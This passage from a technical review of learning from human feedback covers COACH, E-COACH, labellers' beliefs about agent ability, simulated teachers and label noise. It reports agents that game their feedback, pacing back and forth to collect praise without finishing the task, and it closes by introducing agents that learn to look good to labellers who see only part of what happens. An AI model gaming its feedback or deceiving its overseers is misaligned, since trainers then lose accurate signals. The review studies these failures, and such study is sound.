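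MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still when it saw a pink ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first taught it to stay near the ball by giving many rapid rewards, which added up to a large signal. Then they taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER lowered the score for staying below the score for driving forward. With COACH, any positive feedback for staying makes staying more likely.

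They set up that case to show the fault. In ordinary training on the same robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned three of them and tended to forget earlier lessons. But the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately gave less praise as each behaviour improved, which is the style of feedback COACH was built for.

In simulations, neither COACH nor TAMER was always better. Each algorithm was run 99 times on an eight-by-five grid with each of several simulated trainers. When the trainer's feedback was the exact advantage, COACH did best, and 29% of the TAMER runs had still not improved after 100 episodes. When the trainer gave each action a fixed score regardless of the agent's policy, both algorithms did well and TAMER was slightly ahead. Which algorithm suits real people depends on how they give feedback, and the dog experiment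 is the main evidence in COACH's favour.

### What E-COACH repairs

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, point out that COACH's update leaves out the discount factor $\gamma$, so it weights a decision at the tenth step as heavily as one at the start. In their example, an agent can go right for an immediate reward of 10, or left for a reward of 4 followed by one of 10. Going left is worth $4+10\gamma$, which beats going right only if $\gamma$ is above 0.6. When the trainer's feedback consists of these rewards, COACH behaves as if $\gamma$ were 1 and goes left even when $\gamma$ is below 0.6.

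Their variant, episodic COACH or E-COACH, multiplies each update by $\gamma^{t}$, where $t$ is the number of steps since the episode began. It also uses an eligibility trace, a running record of earlier decisions that lets each new signal affect all of them. (COACH can use a trace as well, but its trace fades.) Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges under three kinds of feedback:

- Reward feedback is the immediate reward for the step.
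- Policy feedback is 1 if the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 otherwise.
- Advantage feedback compares the action with the agent's current policy.

"Converges" means reaching a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the policy may not be the best available. In tests on a ten-by-ten grid, E-COACH learned under all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER did badly with immediate rewards and had difficulty with advantages.

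With a trace, feedback on later steps also changes the preference for an earlier action. In the proof for advantage feedback, this does no harm if the trainer knows the policy, because the advantages of the agent's own later actions average out to zero. Suppose, however, that the trainer thinks the robot is clumsier in the far wing than it is. Feedback there will average above zero, and the trace will credit the surplus to whichever turn led to the far wing. The trainer's mistake cancelled out when each signal affected a single action, but with a trace it can push learning in the wrong direction. Shah and colleagues do not analyse this case, since they assume that the trainer gives the stated feedback consistently.

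The proof for policy feedback also assumes that an agent that always acts correctly will receive a 1 at every step forever. In many tasks, though, the feedback ends when the agent reaches the goal. If the goal is four correct steps away and $\gamma$ is 0.9, walking straight there earns a discounted total of about 3.4. Stepping forward and back forever earns a 1 on every second step, for a total of about 5.3, so an agent that maximises its feedback would never reach the goal.

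### Are trainers inconsistent, or do algorithms misinterpret them?

A loop of this kind is a positive reward cycle, a sequence of actions that brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain in feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues saw the effect in simulations where the trainer gave each action a fixed score. Q-learning, the update rule that the cleaning robot used, did poorly because the agent kept delaying the end of the task. Whether this matters outside simulations depends on whether people create such cycles, and whether they remove them when an agent starts to exploit them.

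*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used positive reward cycles to find out what people mean by their feedback. A teacher who treats rewards as incentives should avoid creating these cycles, but one who uses a reward to say "that step was right" has no reason to, because a learner who understands the message will not try to collect the same praise repeatedly. The paper models this learner as starting with many possible target policies and working out which best explains the feedback so far.

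Their task also used a dog on a grid, this time three squares by three. The dog had to go up the left side and along the top to a house in the corner, without entering the garden that filled the other four squares. In the first experiment, 39 people each rated all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog. The ratings from 36 of these people produced at least one positive reward cycle. Each move could earn between −1 and 1, and a lap up the path, down through the garden and back to the start earned 1.20 on average.

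The researchers asked each person whether a dog would prefer, for example, two scoldings and two praises to nothing at all, and used the answers to decide whether that person's ratings made a cycle through the garden a net gain. The ratings therefore can't be explained simply by confusion about what a dog would enjoy. They also fell into recognisable patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction, perhaps because they wanted to teach "stay on the path" before the rest of the task.

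The most informative experiments are three studies in which the learner responded to feedback. In each, Ho and colleagues had 180 people train a learner over ten short "game days". Some learners tried to maximise their feedback, and others interpreted it as a message. Participants easily taught the learners that interpreted it. The learners that maximised it learned to stay on the path, but then walked back and forth collecting praise and often never entered the house. The task was possible, since simulated teachers that gave suitable incentives could train every type of learner. Yet participants who saw their praise being exploited did not reduce it any more than participants with the other learners did.

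In two of the studies the learner explored, taking an action other than its preferred one on 20% of steps, so even a perfectly trained dog would walk the four steps to the house without a mistake on only about 41% of days. The main result was the same with and without exploration. But the analysis mostly covers rewards for correct steps, so it doesn't show how people rated the random ones.

In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, 37 participants trained a dog that improved over several days according to a script, and rated its ability at the end of each day. The researchers set the dog's chance of a wrong step with a number called epsilon, and participants' ratings followed it very closely, with an average correlation of 0.95. The ratings show that people can judge how often an agent errs. They don't show whether people can tell a deliberate or random trial from a settled habit, because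 the dog had no underlying preference that differed from its random behaviour.

All this gives another explanation for feedback that looks unreliable. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), fifty people rated agents live in three simulated tasks and gave very different ratings to almost identical moments within the same run. The paper takes this as strong evidence that human feedback is inconsistent. Some of it surely is, but the same ratings could come from people who had changed their minds about the agent between the two moments, or who wanted to say something different the second time. Two experiments in *Punishment* support the idea that the message matters. People expected a punishment that carried a message but caused the offender no loss to work as well as one that caused a real loss.

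The communication account does not fully explain the virtual-dog ratings. In its simple form, a correct step earns a reward and an incorrect one a punishment, whatever the learner did before. But the bad dog and the alright dog got opposite responses for the same step. Ho and colleagues suggest a possible extension when they discuss research on praise in schools. Learners who think a teacher knows their ability may take praise as a sign that the teacher thinks little of it. A model could therefore include the teacher's belief about the learner's competence, though Ho and colleagues did not build one. An agent with such a model might recognise that the +5 for corridor A came from someone who thought the agent usually ended up in the loading bay.

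The advantage does not fit people's feedback perfectly either. In a longer version of the scripted experiment, the dog performed flawlessly for seven days in a row, so the advantage of each correct step was zero by then. People's rewards had fallen steadily, as the advantage predicts, but were still about 0.4 on a scale that ended at 1. This would make sense if people also use praise to confirm that a step is right. Ho took part in both lines of research, and his 2019 paper allows that people may mix strategies.

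If people are mainly communicating, an algorithm that interprets their messages properly could undo much of the damage done by reward cycles and shifting baselines. It could help much less with the trainer who thinks corridor B is a dead end, because that trainer's message is already clear, and an agent that understood it would learn to stay out of B.

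## What if labellers mistake exploration for a lasting weakness?

In the earlier example of the open stairwell in corridor B, corridor A might be worth 6. A trip through B might be worth 8 if the robot drives straight past the stairs and −32 if it falls. A labeller who expects the exploring robot to keep weaving after training, and to fall on one trip in ten, values B at $0.9\times8+0.1\times(-32)=4$ and prefers A. Any expected fall rate above 5% switches the labeller's preference from B to A.

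Dandekar and colleagues worked out a theory of labellers who misjudge what an agent will be able to do. They developed it with lasting limits in mind, such as too little training data or a robot's physical weaknesses, so applying it to exploration takes an extra step. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and, in revised form, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

### Which future does the labeller imagine?

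Their belief-based model and the regret model of Knox and colleagues share a formula. Each gives a clip $\sigma$ a score, and the labeller is more likely to prefer the clip with the higher score:

$$S(\sigma)=\sum_t\gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t),\qquad P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\alpha S(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\alpha S(\sigma^1)}+e^{\alpha S(\sigma^2)}}$$

$A^{\pi}$ is again the advantage, measured against a policy $\pi$. The number $\alpha$ sets how consistently the labeller picks the clip with the higher score, from a coin toss at 0 to every time at very high values.

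The models differ only in $\pi$. The regret model uses the optimal policy, so a clip scores 0 if every action in it is the best one available, and less than 0 otherwise. The belief-based model uses $\pi_{\text{belief}}$, the policy that the labeller imagines the agent will follow after training. COACH also relied on advantages, but measured them against the agent's current policy.

Suppose that choosing a corridor is a single step that commits the robot, that the two clips start at the same junction, and that $\alpha=1$. Under the regret model, the labeller compares 8 with 6 and prefers B with probability 88%. Under the belief-based model, the labeller who expects falls compares 4 with 6 and prefers B with probability 12%. The baseline is the same for both clips and cancels out, so the labeller's beliefs matter here only through how they expect the robot to cope further along, not through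 what they think it usually does at the junction.

A labeller who really followed the regret model would be very forgiving of exploration. Knox and colleagues show that when every action has a certain result, the regret of a clip comes down to

$$V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*$ is the best return available from a state. Regret is then the drop in the best available return over the course of the clip. Now let the robot turn round whenever it likes, and suppose it spends four seconds going a short way into B and back to the junction. At 1 point per ten seconds, it has lost 0.4. The best return from the junction is still 8, so the regret is 0.4. In another clip, the robot spends the same four seconds driving steadily down A. It has also lost 0.4, and it would lose another 0.4 getting back to the junction, so the regret is 0.8. The labeller should slightly prefer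 the clip in which the robot dithers.

Probably few people would choose that clip, but the evidence for the regret model is better than this example suggests. Knox and colleagues collected Mechanical Turk workers' preferences about a delivery task on a grid, and regret predicted the workers' choices better than the sum of rewards within each clip did. Reward functions fitted with the regret model also tended to produce better policies. But they compared regret with summed reward, and a labeller who imagines a perfect agent gives the same answers under the regret model and the belief-based model. Evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip therefore cannot show which future they have in mind.

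The standard people apply also depends on how they are asked for their judgement. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports experiments that showed participants the quantities behind a preference model, trained them to follow one, or reworded the question. Each method brought people's choices closer to at least one of the models studied.

### A safe action and a risky one

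Knox and colleagues used a small decision problem to show why a labeller should judge decisions rather than outcomes. The agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a risky one that wins a prize or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better if the prize is above 10. But a perfectly consistent labeller who compares outcomes will always rank a win above the safe result and the safe result above a loss, so the labels are the same whether the prize is 9 or 11. A labeller who judges the decision will prefer the safe action when the prize is 9 and the risky one when it is 11.

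Dandekar and colleagues adapted this problem by replacing the coin toss with a decision by the agent. The safe action still earns 0. The risky action leads to a second state, where the agent must choose between an action that earns 10 and one that loses 10. The labeller sees only the first step of each path and must say which is better.

If the agent picks the winning action with probability $p$, the risky path is worth

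$$10p-10(1-p)=20p-10$$

which is above 0 only if $p$ is above one half. A labeller who follows the regret model assumes that $p=1$ and always prefers the risky path. One who follows the belief-based model uses whatever $p$ seems realistic. Ignoring discounting, and taking 0.3 as an example of a clumsy agent, the possible results are these:

| $p$ the labeller imagines | $p$ of the finished agent | Labeller prefers | Return | Return given up |
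|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Risky path | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | Risky path | −4 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | Safe path | 0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Safe path | 0 | 0 |

The agent controls its own choice in the second state, but Dandekar and colleagues point out that the path is still risky from the labeller's point of view, because the labeller can influence only the step that the clip shows. The later steps depend on what the agent has become by then.

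A labeller who mistook exploration for a permanent weakness would end up in the third row, but ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration would not be enough to put them there. If the winning action is the greedy one, an agent that explores with probability $\epsilon$ picks it with probability $1-\epsilon/2$. Even with $\epsilon=0.5$, that is 0.75, and the risky path is still worth 5, so the labeller would give the right label despite being wrong about the agent's future.

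The mistake matters only if the penalty for a slip is much larger than the reward for success, or if the agent must avoid slipping many times in a row. If the penalty for losing were 100 instead of 10, the labeller would switch to the safe path once $\epsilon$ passed about 0.18. If the original prize lay at the end of a ledge, with a 5% chance of falling at each step, the chance of reaching it would drop below one half at the fourteenth step. A labeller who believes that a 10% exploration rate is permanent should therefore accept a ledge of thirteen steps but reject one of fourteen. Labellers are likely to make this error on short cuts past stairwells and along cliffs, but the same false belief can be harmless on an open floor.

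### How much return can the mistake cost?

To measure the damage, Dandekar and colleagues needed a standard for what a labeller ought to believe. For any fixed set of pairs, at least one way of labelling them leads to the best policy that training on them can produce. The ideal belief is one that would make a labeller give those labels. The resulting policy may be far from perfect, so the ideal labeller does not always expect perfection. Expecting perfection would be right if there were endless noiseless labels and the agent could represent any policy.

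They then suppose that the labeller's value for one action in one state differs from the ideal value by $\delta$, and prove that

$$J(\pi_{\delta})\ \ge\ J(\pi^{*}_{\text{post}})-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $J$ is the expected discounted return, $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$ is the best policy that training can produce, and $\pi_\delta$ is the policy that the mistaken labels produce.

The bound holds because a wrong value reverses a label only if the error is bigger than the true gap between the two actions, so each wrong action loses at most $\delta$. In the worst case, the agent faces the same choice at every step. Discounting shrinks the later losses, so the total loss is at most $\delta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \delta/(1-\gamma)$.

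In the stairwell example, the labeller values B at 4 when it is worth 8, so $\delta=4$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the bound allows a loss of up to 40. The robot actually loses 2, because A is only 2 points worse than B and the robot chooses a corridor only once, at the start. If it faced the junction at every step, it would lose 20. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound rises to 400, but the loss from a single choice at the start is still 2. A labeller who expected falls on 4% of trips would value B at 6.4, which is off by 1.6, but would still prefer B, so the error would cause no loss. The bound is therefore a poor estimate of the actual loss, although it does limit it. The 2026 version adds a bound that accounts for how often the agent visits the misjudged state, and another for noisy labels.

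The proof depends on strong assumptions. Each clip shows a single action, and the labels contain no noise, so $\alpha$ is infinite. The policy is tabular, with a separate entry for each state, so a label about the junction cannot change the robot's behaviour anywhere else. The trained policy follows every label and is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state.

The last assumption suits an agent that will stop exploring when training ends, but the others are less realistic. Christiano and colleagues used clips that contained many actions. They also used one neural network to supply the reward everywhere, so a label about one corridor could affect behaviour in another.

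The assumption that the labeller is wrong about only one action also fits this case badly, because someone who thinks the robot will always weave will misjudge every narrow passage in the building. If every value can be off by up to $\delta$, the labeller may overrate one action at a junction and underrate the other. Each wrong choice can then lose $2\delta$ in value, and the same reasoning gives a bound of $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

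The preprint's proof covers the case where a labeller overrates an inferior action. The same argument applies to the stairwell example, where the labeller underrates the best action. The proof also assumes that the ideal belief accurately estimates the value of actions under the best policy. The definition doesn't require this accuracy, since a belief can be quite wrong about those values and still lead to all the right labels.

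### What happened in a simulated gridworld

Dandekar and colleagues used simulated labellers in a gridworld to test the effect of wrong beliefs. They used 100 trajectories and gave the agent one of four levels of action noise (0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5), which represented a lasting limit on the agent. They separately varied the noise level that the labeller assumed when comparing trajectories, giving sixteen combinations. They used 20 random seeds and a discount factor of 0.7.

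For exploration, the results to look at are those for an agent with no noise of its own:

| Noise the labeller assumed | Return of the noiseless agent | Share of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | 44% |

The labeller in the lower three rows wrongly expects the finished agent to be clumsy. Someone who saw an epsilon-greedy agent making random moves and mistook them for a permanent fault would expect the same. In this gridworld, the agent lost more than half of its return when the labeller assumed a noise level of just 0.1, which is an ordinary exploration rate.

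Applying these figures to temporary exploration is an inference. Dandekar and colleagues did not simulate an agent that explored during training and then stopped, and they did not model how a labeller would arrive at the false belief. They gave each simulated labeller a noise level to assume, whereas a person has to guess it from clips. Some people will guess well, and others may not think about the finished agent at all. The table shows how much harm the belief could do if labellers held it firmly and applied it consistently.

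The size of the loss also depends on this task. With a discount factor of 0.7, a reward five steps away counts for only 17% of its value, so distant rewards have little effect on the agent's choices. The loss might have been smaller, or absent, in a gridworld with fewer hazards or a wider gap between the good and bad routes, for the same reason that $\epsilon=0.5$ did no harm in the safe-or-risky example.

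The return fell most when the labeller assumed noise of 0.3, and fell by about the same amount at 0.1 and 0.5. This is consistent with the theory, because only the order of the two clips affects a label, and a larger error in their values can put some pairs back in the right order. The table therefore does not show a fixed loss of return for each increase in pessimism.

Dandekar and colleagues found that the opposite error, assuming that a noisy agent is perfect, also often led to worse results. In most cases, the agent earned the best return when the labeller assumed its true noise level. The exception was an agent with a true noise level of 0.1, which earned a better return under a different assumption.

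The theory allows for this exception because it defines the ideal belief by the labels it leads to. With a limited set of trajectories, a slightly wrong belief may produce more useful labels than a correct one. But this definition also makes the theory harder to test, because although it is supported when the matched belief does best, any other belief that does best may have been the ideal one. The simulation supports the practical claim that labellers' assumptions can matter a great deal more strongly than it supports the exact definition of the ideal belief.

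### Can a video change people's preferences?

This matters mainly if people consider an agent's abilities when they compare clips. Dandekar and colleagues tested whether they do in a driving study with human labellers. They recruited 259 people and analysed the answers of 138. Some participants first watched a video of safe driving, some watched one of unsafe driving, and a control group watched neither. Each participant then judged 15 pairs of clips.

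People who had seen safe driving had different preferences from people who had seen unsafe driving (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta, a measure of how far two groups' scores are separated, was 0.31. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. If there were no ties, a delta of 0.31 would mean that a random score from one group would be higher than a random score from the other about 66% of the time. The difference is noticeable, but the groups overlap a great deal. Dandekar and colleagues take the result as confirmation that beliefs about an agent's capabilities affect preferences and that a simple intervention can change them.

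But neither group differed reliably from the control group. The videos may each have shifted people slightly in opposite directions, so that only the difference between the two video groups was large enough to detect. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 46 people, too few to detect a small shift. Or one video may have caused nearly all of the difference, and the study cannot show which. It therefore doesn't establish what people assume about an agent when they haven't been primed, as labellers usually haven't.

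The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. This may have reduced the noise from people who were guessing, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. A video can affect how confident people feel as well as what they prefer. If unsafe driving left some participants unsure about close calls, their doubtful answers would drop out, while similar answers from the safe-driving group might stay in. The groups would then differ partly because the filter had kept different kinds of answers. Ordinary preference datasets contain plenty of hesitant answers too, and the size of the effect across all of them could be smaller. (Three groups also allow three comparisons. The usual correction for that would require a p-value below about 0.017, and an uncorrected 0.015 only just meets it.)

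The driving study does not test whether people confuse exploration with incompetence, because no participant had to decide whether a car's swerve was a random trial that would stop after training or a fault that would remain. Its result makes it plausible that once people have judged an agent's ability, that judgment can influence their preferences. The questionnaires of Hilpert and colleagues address an earlier step, since some of their viewers took exploration for a failure to learn. But nobody in those studies compared clips, and nobody in the driving study watched an agent explore. The most useful next experiment would show labellers the same weaving robot, tell half of them that the weaving will stop, and keep every answer.

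Dandekar and colleagues recommend bringing labellers' beliefs about the agent closer to what it will be able to do. In the published version, they distinguish this from manipulation because calibration is meant to give labellers a truthful picture, while a misleading video could push their answers whichever way the developer wanted. They admit that finding the ideal belief may require knowledge nobody has, such as exactly how the learning process will turn out.

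Exploration should be an easier case than most. A developer usually can't tell a labeller how well a robot will handle stairs after another month of training. But the developer set $\epsilon$, knows which moves the program chose at random and whether those random moves will continue, and could tell the labeller all of this in a sentence. The labeller would still need some idea of the faults that will remain.

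### Correcting for the labeller's assumption

Another approach changes how the algorithm interprets the labels, rather than what the labeller believes. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem with methods that score every action by its advantage under the optimal policy. These methods treat all clips as if an optimal agent had produced them. In one of its examples, a weak policy gets 10 by going through one state, while the optimal policy gets 20 by going through another. Each outcome makes a different state look preferable. An algorithm that doesn't account for the difference in policies will treat the contradiction as chance in the environment, and may end up ranking the wrong state higher.

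Their remedy is to attach to each clip a record of the policy that generated it. The score for an action then becomes

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi^*}(s)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the clip and $\pi^*$ is the optimal one. The usual optimal advantage has $Q^{\pi^*}$ in place of $Q^{\pi}$. The difference is that the new score includes the cost of everything the weaker policy will get wrong after this action.

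This is easy to apply to the stairwell, although Cho and colleagues were not writing about labellers who misread exploration. The labeller watches a weaving robot, assumes it will go on weaving, and prefers A. An algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour after the clip infers that A is the better corridor. An algorithm with the information that the robot was exploring can instead interpret the label using the labeller's mistaken assumption that the weaving will continue. For a robot that weaves, B is worth 4 and A is worth 6, so these values predict a preference for A even if B is the best corridor for a robot that drives straight, and the label no longer counts against B.

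Cho and colleagues reported clear improvements on simulated robot-control tasks, including when the clips came from policies of differing quality. Those results show that it helps to track which policy produced each clip. But the correction also depends on people judging a clip as though the agent will keep following that policy, and the results don't show that they do.

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators judge an unfinished piece of behaviour partly by where they expect it to lead. In their illustration, one segment lies on the best path but has earned nothing yet, while another leads to a worse outcome. An evaluator who imagines a good continuation prefers the first, but one who imagines a bad continuation may prefer the second. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research on how people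 think about alternatives and future outcomes, and their method improved results on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and human preference datasets. They did not measure what any evaluator imagined, so they have not tested this reversal directly.

If evaluators do differ in this way, recording the policy behind the clip solves only part of the problem. Suppose a labeller knows that the weaving will stop, but also knows that corridor B has a steep ramp that will slow even a steady robot, and so values B at 5. This labeller has a good reason to prefer A to B. An algorithm designed to assume that labellers are judging a permanently weaving robot will attribute the preference to the weaving and may keep treating B as the better corridor, so a correction meant for mistaken labels can discard a sound one. A developer who tells labellers that exploration will end therefore also has to update the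 algorithm's assumption about what they know.

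## How do mistaken judgements change the learned reward and the agent's behaviour?

Suppose a clip of the delivery robot exploring is worth 1 unit more than a clip of a routine trip. Under the preference formula of Christiano and colleagues, an accurate labeller prefers the exploratory clip with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73.

Some labellers carelessly press the wrong key on 20% of pairs. They still choose the exploratory clip with probability $0.8\times0.73+0.2\times0.27=0.64$. Others never press the wrong key, but take 2 units off the exploratory clip because the robot's movements look erratic. To them it is 1 unit worse than the routine trip, so they choose it with probability 0.27.

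| Labellers | Chance of preferring the exploratory clip | Majority of 11 labels is wrong | Majority of 101 labels is wrong | Difference the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.73 | 5% | Almost never | +1 |
| Careless on 20% of pairs | 0.64 | 17% | 0.2% | +0.57 |
| Take off 2 units | 0.27 | 95% | Almost always | −1 |

Collecting more labels makes up for labellers' carelessness, but if they all share the same prejudice, it only makes the reward model fit the wrong preference more closely.

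### How the penalty enters the reward

Let $R(\sigma)$ be the true return of a clip, $n(\sigma)$ the number of steps in it that look erratic, and $b$ the amount that labellers take off for each one. They prefer the first clip with probability

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left[R(\sigma^1)-R(\sigma^2)-b\,(n(\sigma^1)-n(\sigma^2))\right]\right)}$$

The fitting procedure looks for rewards that reproduce these probabilities. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference between the two clips' scores, so with enough labels and a flexible enough reward model, the learned rewards must add up to

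$$\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)=R(\sigma)-b\,n(\sigma)+c$$

where $c$ is a constant that makes no difference to any comparison. The labels would be the same if erratic movement really did cost $b$ per step, so the fitting procedure cannot tell a false belief from a true one. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a more general result. If people judge what they believe happened, and the same events always look the same to them, unlimited comparisons recover the return that people believe in.

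The agent then treats the penalty like any other negative reward. Suppose corridor B is worth 8, corridor A is worth 6, and each trip through B contains one erratic-looking step. A penalty of $b=1$ reduces B's value to 7, so the robot still prefers it. With $b=3$, B's value falls to 5 and the robot switches to A, even though B is really worth 2 points more per trip. The penalty cancels out when both clips look equally erratic. It may therefore matter little at the start of training, when the agent does everything clumsily, and more once some of its behaviour looks steady.

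Cancellation may also explain an apparent counter-example from language models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a systematic shift in ratings barely hurt reward models, while random errors did more damage. Shifting all the ratings together leaves the answers in mostly the same order. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) instead addresses errors that favour particular kinds of answer, and predicts that reward models will learn them.

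Random errors can still distort a reward. If labellers reverse 20% of their choices, no clip can win more than 80% of its comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of only 1.39. In direct comparisons, a trip that is truly 2 points worse than another then looks 0.99 worse, and a fall down the stairs that is 40 points worse looks 1.39 worse. An agent trained on those numbers could take far too many risks to save a little time. The developer can correct for this by including the right error rate in the formula, as Christiano and colleagues did when they allowed for random answers.

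### Simulated teachers and their mistakes

Much of the evidence on imperfect labels comes from programs that imitate people. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with six of these simulated teachers:

| Teacher | How it compares two clips |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Usually prefers the better clip, but chooses by the preference formula |
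| Mistake | Chooses like the oracle, then reverses 10% of its answers at random |
| Skip | Discards the pair if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to rewards near the end of the clip |

They tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each combination. One was a new version of Christiano and colleagues' method. The other, PEBBLE, reuses old experience and updates the rewards in that experience whenever the reward model changes. Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers but often did badly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. On a hard task with a four-legged walker, skipping pairs or calling them equal worked better than answering every question correctly.

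So reversing 10% of the labels at random was enough to cause problems. *SENIOR* (2025) also reports that 10% wrong feedback seriously damaged learning. These results are consistent with the calculation above, which assumed many labels for the same pair. In B-Pref, a limited number of labels (500 to 2,000 for the walking tasks, 10,000 or 20,000 for the robot-arm tasks) had to cover a huge range of movements, so a wrong label about an unusual movement may have had no correct labels to offset it. Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, but it helped very little.

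None of the six teachers marks a clip down for looking erratic. The myopic one comes closest, because it consistently gives later steps more weight. On the walking tasks, each clip lasted 50 steps. Lee and colleagues used a discount of 0.9, so the last ten steps carried about 65% of the weight. If a robot discovered something useful early in the clip and then turned back, this teacher would judge it mostly on the turning back. In discussing their results, Lee and colleagues do not mention how the myopic teacher affected learning.

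Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call B-Pref a promising step but object that its errors are based neither on human data nor on research on cognitive biases. They also describe its mistakes as systematic, although its mistake teacher reverses labels at random. They want models of people that differ from person to person, depend on the situation and change over time. B-Pref's teachers do little of this. They judge a clip by its rewards alone, whereas people's ratings of a step in the virtual-dog experiment depended on how the dog had behaved before.

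More recent simulations have tied errors to what the agent does. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, made mistakes more likely for clips with particular features. In some of these settings, a leading method for coping with wrong labels did much worse, and in most settings a method without this protection beat it. This may be because cleaning methods often look for labels that conflict with the reward model's predictions. When many labels share the same error, the predictions may already match them, so the cleaning could remove correct labels instead.

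### Do real labels contain such a penalty?

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared people's labels with the true reward in two datasets of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in the other. Random answers would contradict it only about half the time. If the datasets are large enough to rule out chance, the labellers must have consistently preferred something that the reward did not measure, although the paper calls the disagreement noise.

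*Residual Reward Models* (2025) suggests what that might be. Five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's total reward displayed above it as a tiebreaker. In one kind of pair, most volunteers still chose the clip with the lower reward. According to the paper, behaviour can score well and still "look clumsy or indirect to a person watching it". This is the closest thing to direct human evidence for the 2-unit deduction, but it is one remark, without a count, about a small study that did not test exploration.

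A dislike of clumsy movement isn't always a mistake. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated cheetah to run, once on human preferences and once on a reward for forward speed. A cheetah that slid forward lying down scored higher under the speed reward than one that stood still. The agent trained on human preferences moved more naturally, while the agent trained on speed was more aggressive and sometimes rolled over. When people disagree with a programmed reward, the reward may be at fault. Rating an agent lower for awkward movement is a mistake only when the movement does no harm or will stop after training.

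### Checking feedback against a reward

An agent that also has a correct reward can use it to detect bad feedback. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020) assume that feedback is often wrong in particular situations. For example, someone who does not know the limits of a robot arm's joints may approve of a short path that the arm cannot follow, but judge its other movements well.

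Their algorithm, REPaIR, records the highest total reward the agent has earned in any episode that included a given action and a given response to it. It gives approval of the action a trust score

$$t=\frac{R_{\max}(s,a)-\min R_{\max}}{\max R_{\max}-\min R_{\max}}$$

where the minimum and maximum cover all the actions recorded so far. Disapproval gets $1-t$. The algorithm keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with very low trust, and ignores the rest.

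Suppose the robot's recorded totals range from −10 to 8. It earned the 8 on a trip through B, but the trainer disapproved when it turned into B. The trust in that disapproval is $1-18/18=0$, so the algorithm changes it to approval. The trainer also approved of A, where the best total was 6, and the trust in that approval is $16/18\approx0.89$. With the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.85 that the paper used for one of its algorithms, the approval of A is left unchanged.

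The correction can work only if the robot reaches the end of B at least once, which an epsilon-greedy robot that makes a new choice at every metre will almost never do. REPaIR also needs a reward that reliably measures the final result, and people often train agents by feedback because they don't have one. It is most useful where success is easy to detect but progress is not. For instance, a scanner at the far wing could register each parcel while a person judged the driving.

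Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR on a simulated task of sorting objects into two bins. A simulated critic gave correct feedback in some states and wrong feedback in the others. They added REPaIR to three learning methods and compared each combination with ten versions of the original method, each set to a different level of trust in the feedback. When the critic was right in 40% of states, REPaIR did significantly better than eight of the ten versions of one method and all ten versions of the other two. When the critic was always right, REPaIR discarded some correct feedback and, for two of the methods, did significantly worse than five or six of the ten versions as a result.

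They also trained a real robot arm to grasp a cup. Its feedback came from an object detector, and the gripper completely hid the cup from the camera in a quarter of the positions. The average score was 1,788 with REPaIR, against 1,680 and 1,027 for two versions without it. But each version had only five runs, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.44). No person gave feedback in either experiment, so the paper shows how to repair errors tied to certain states, but not whether people's errors about exploration follow that pattern.

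### Paying to look good

If the agent has no separate reward to check against, it learns whatever looks best to the labeller. Lang and colleagues work out the consequences when the agent observes everything but the labeller sees only part of what happens and forms beliefs about the rest.

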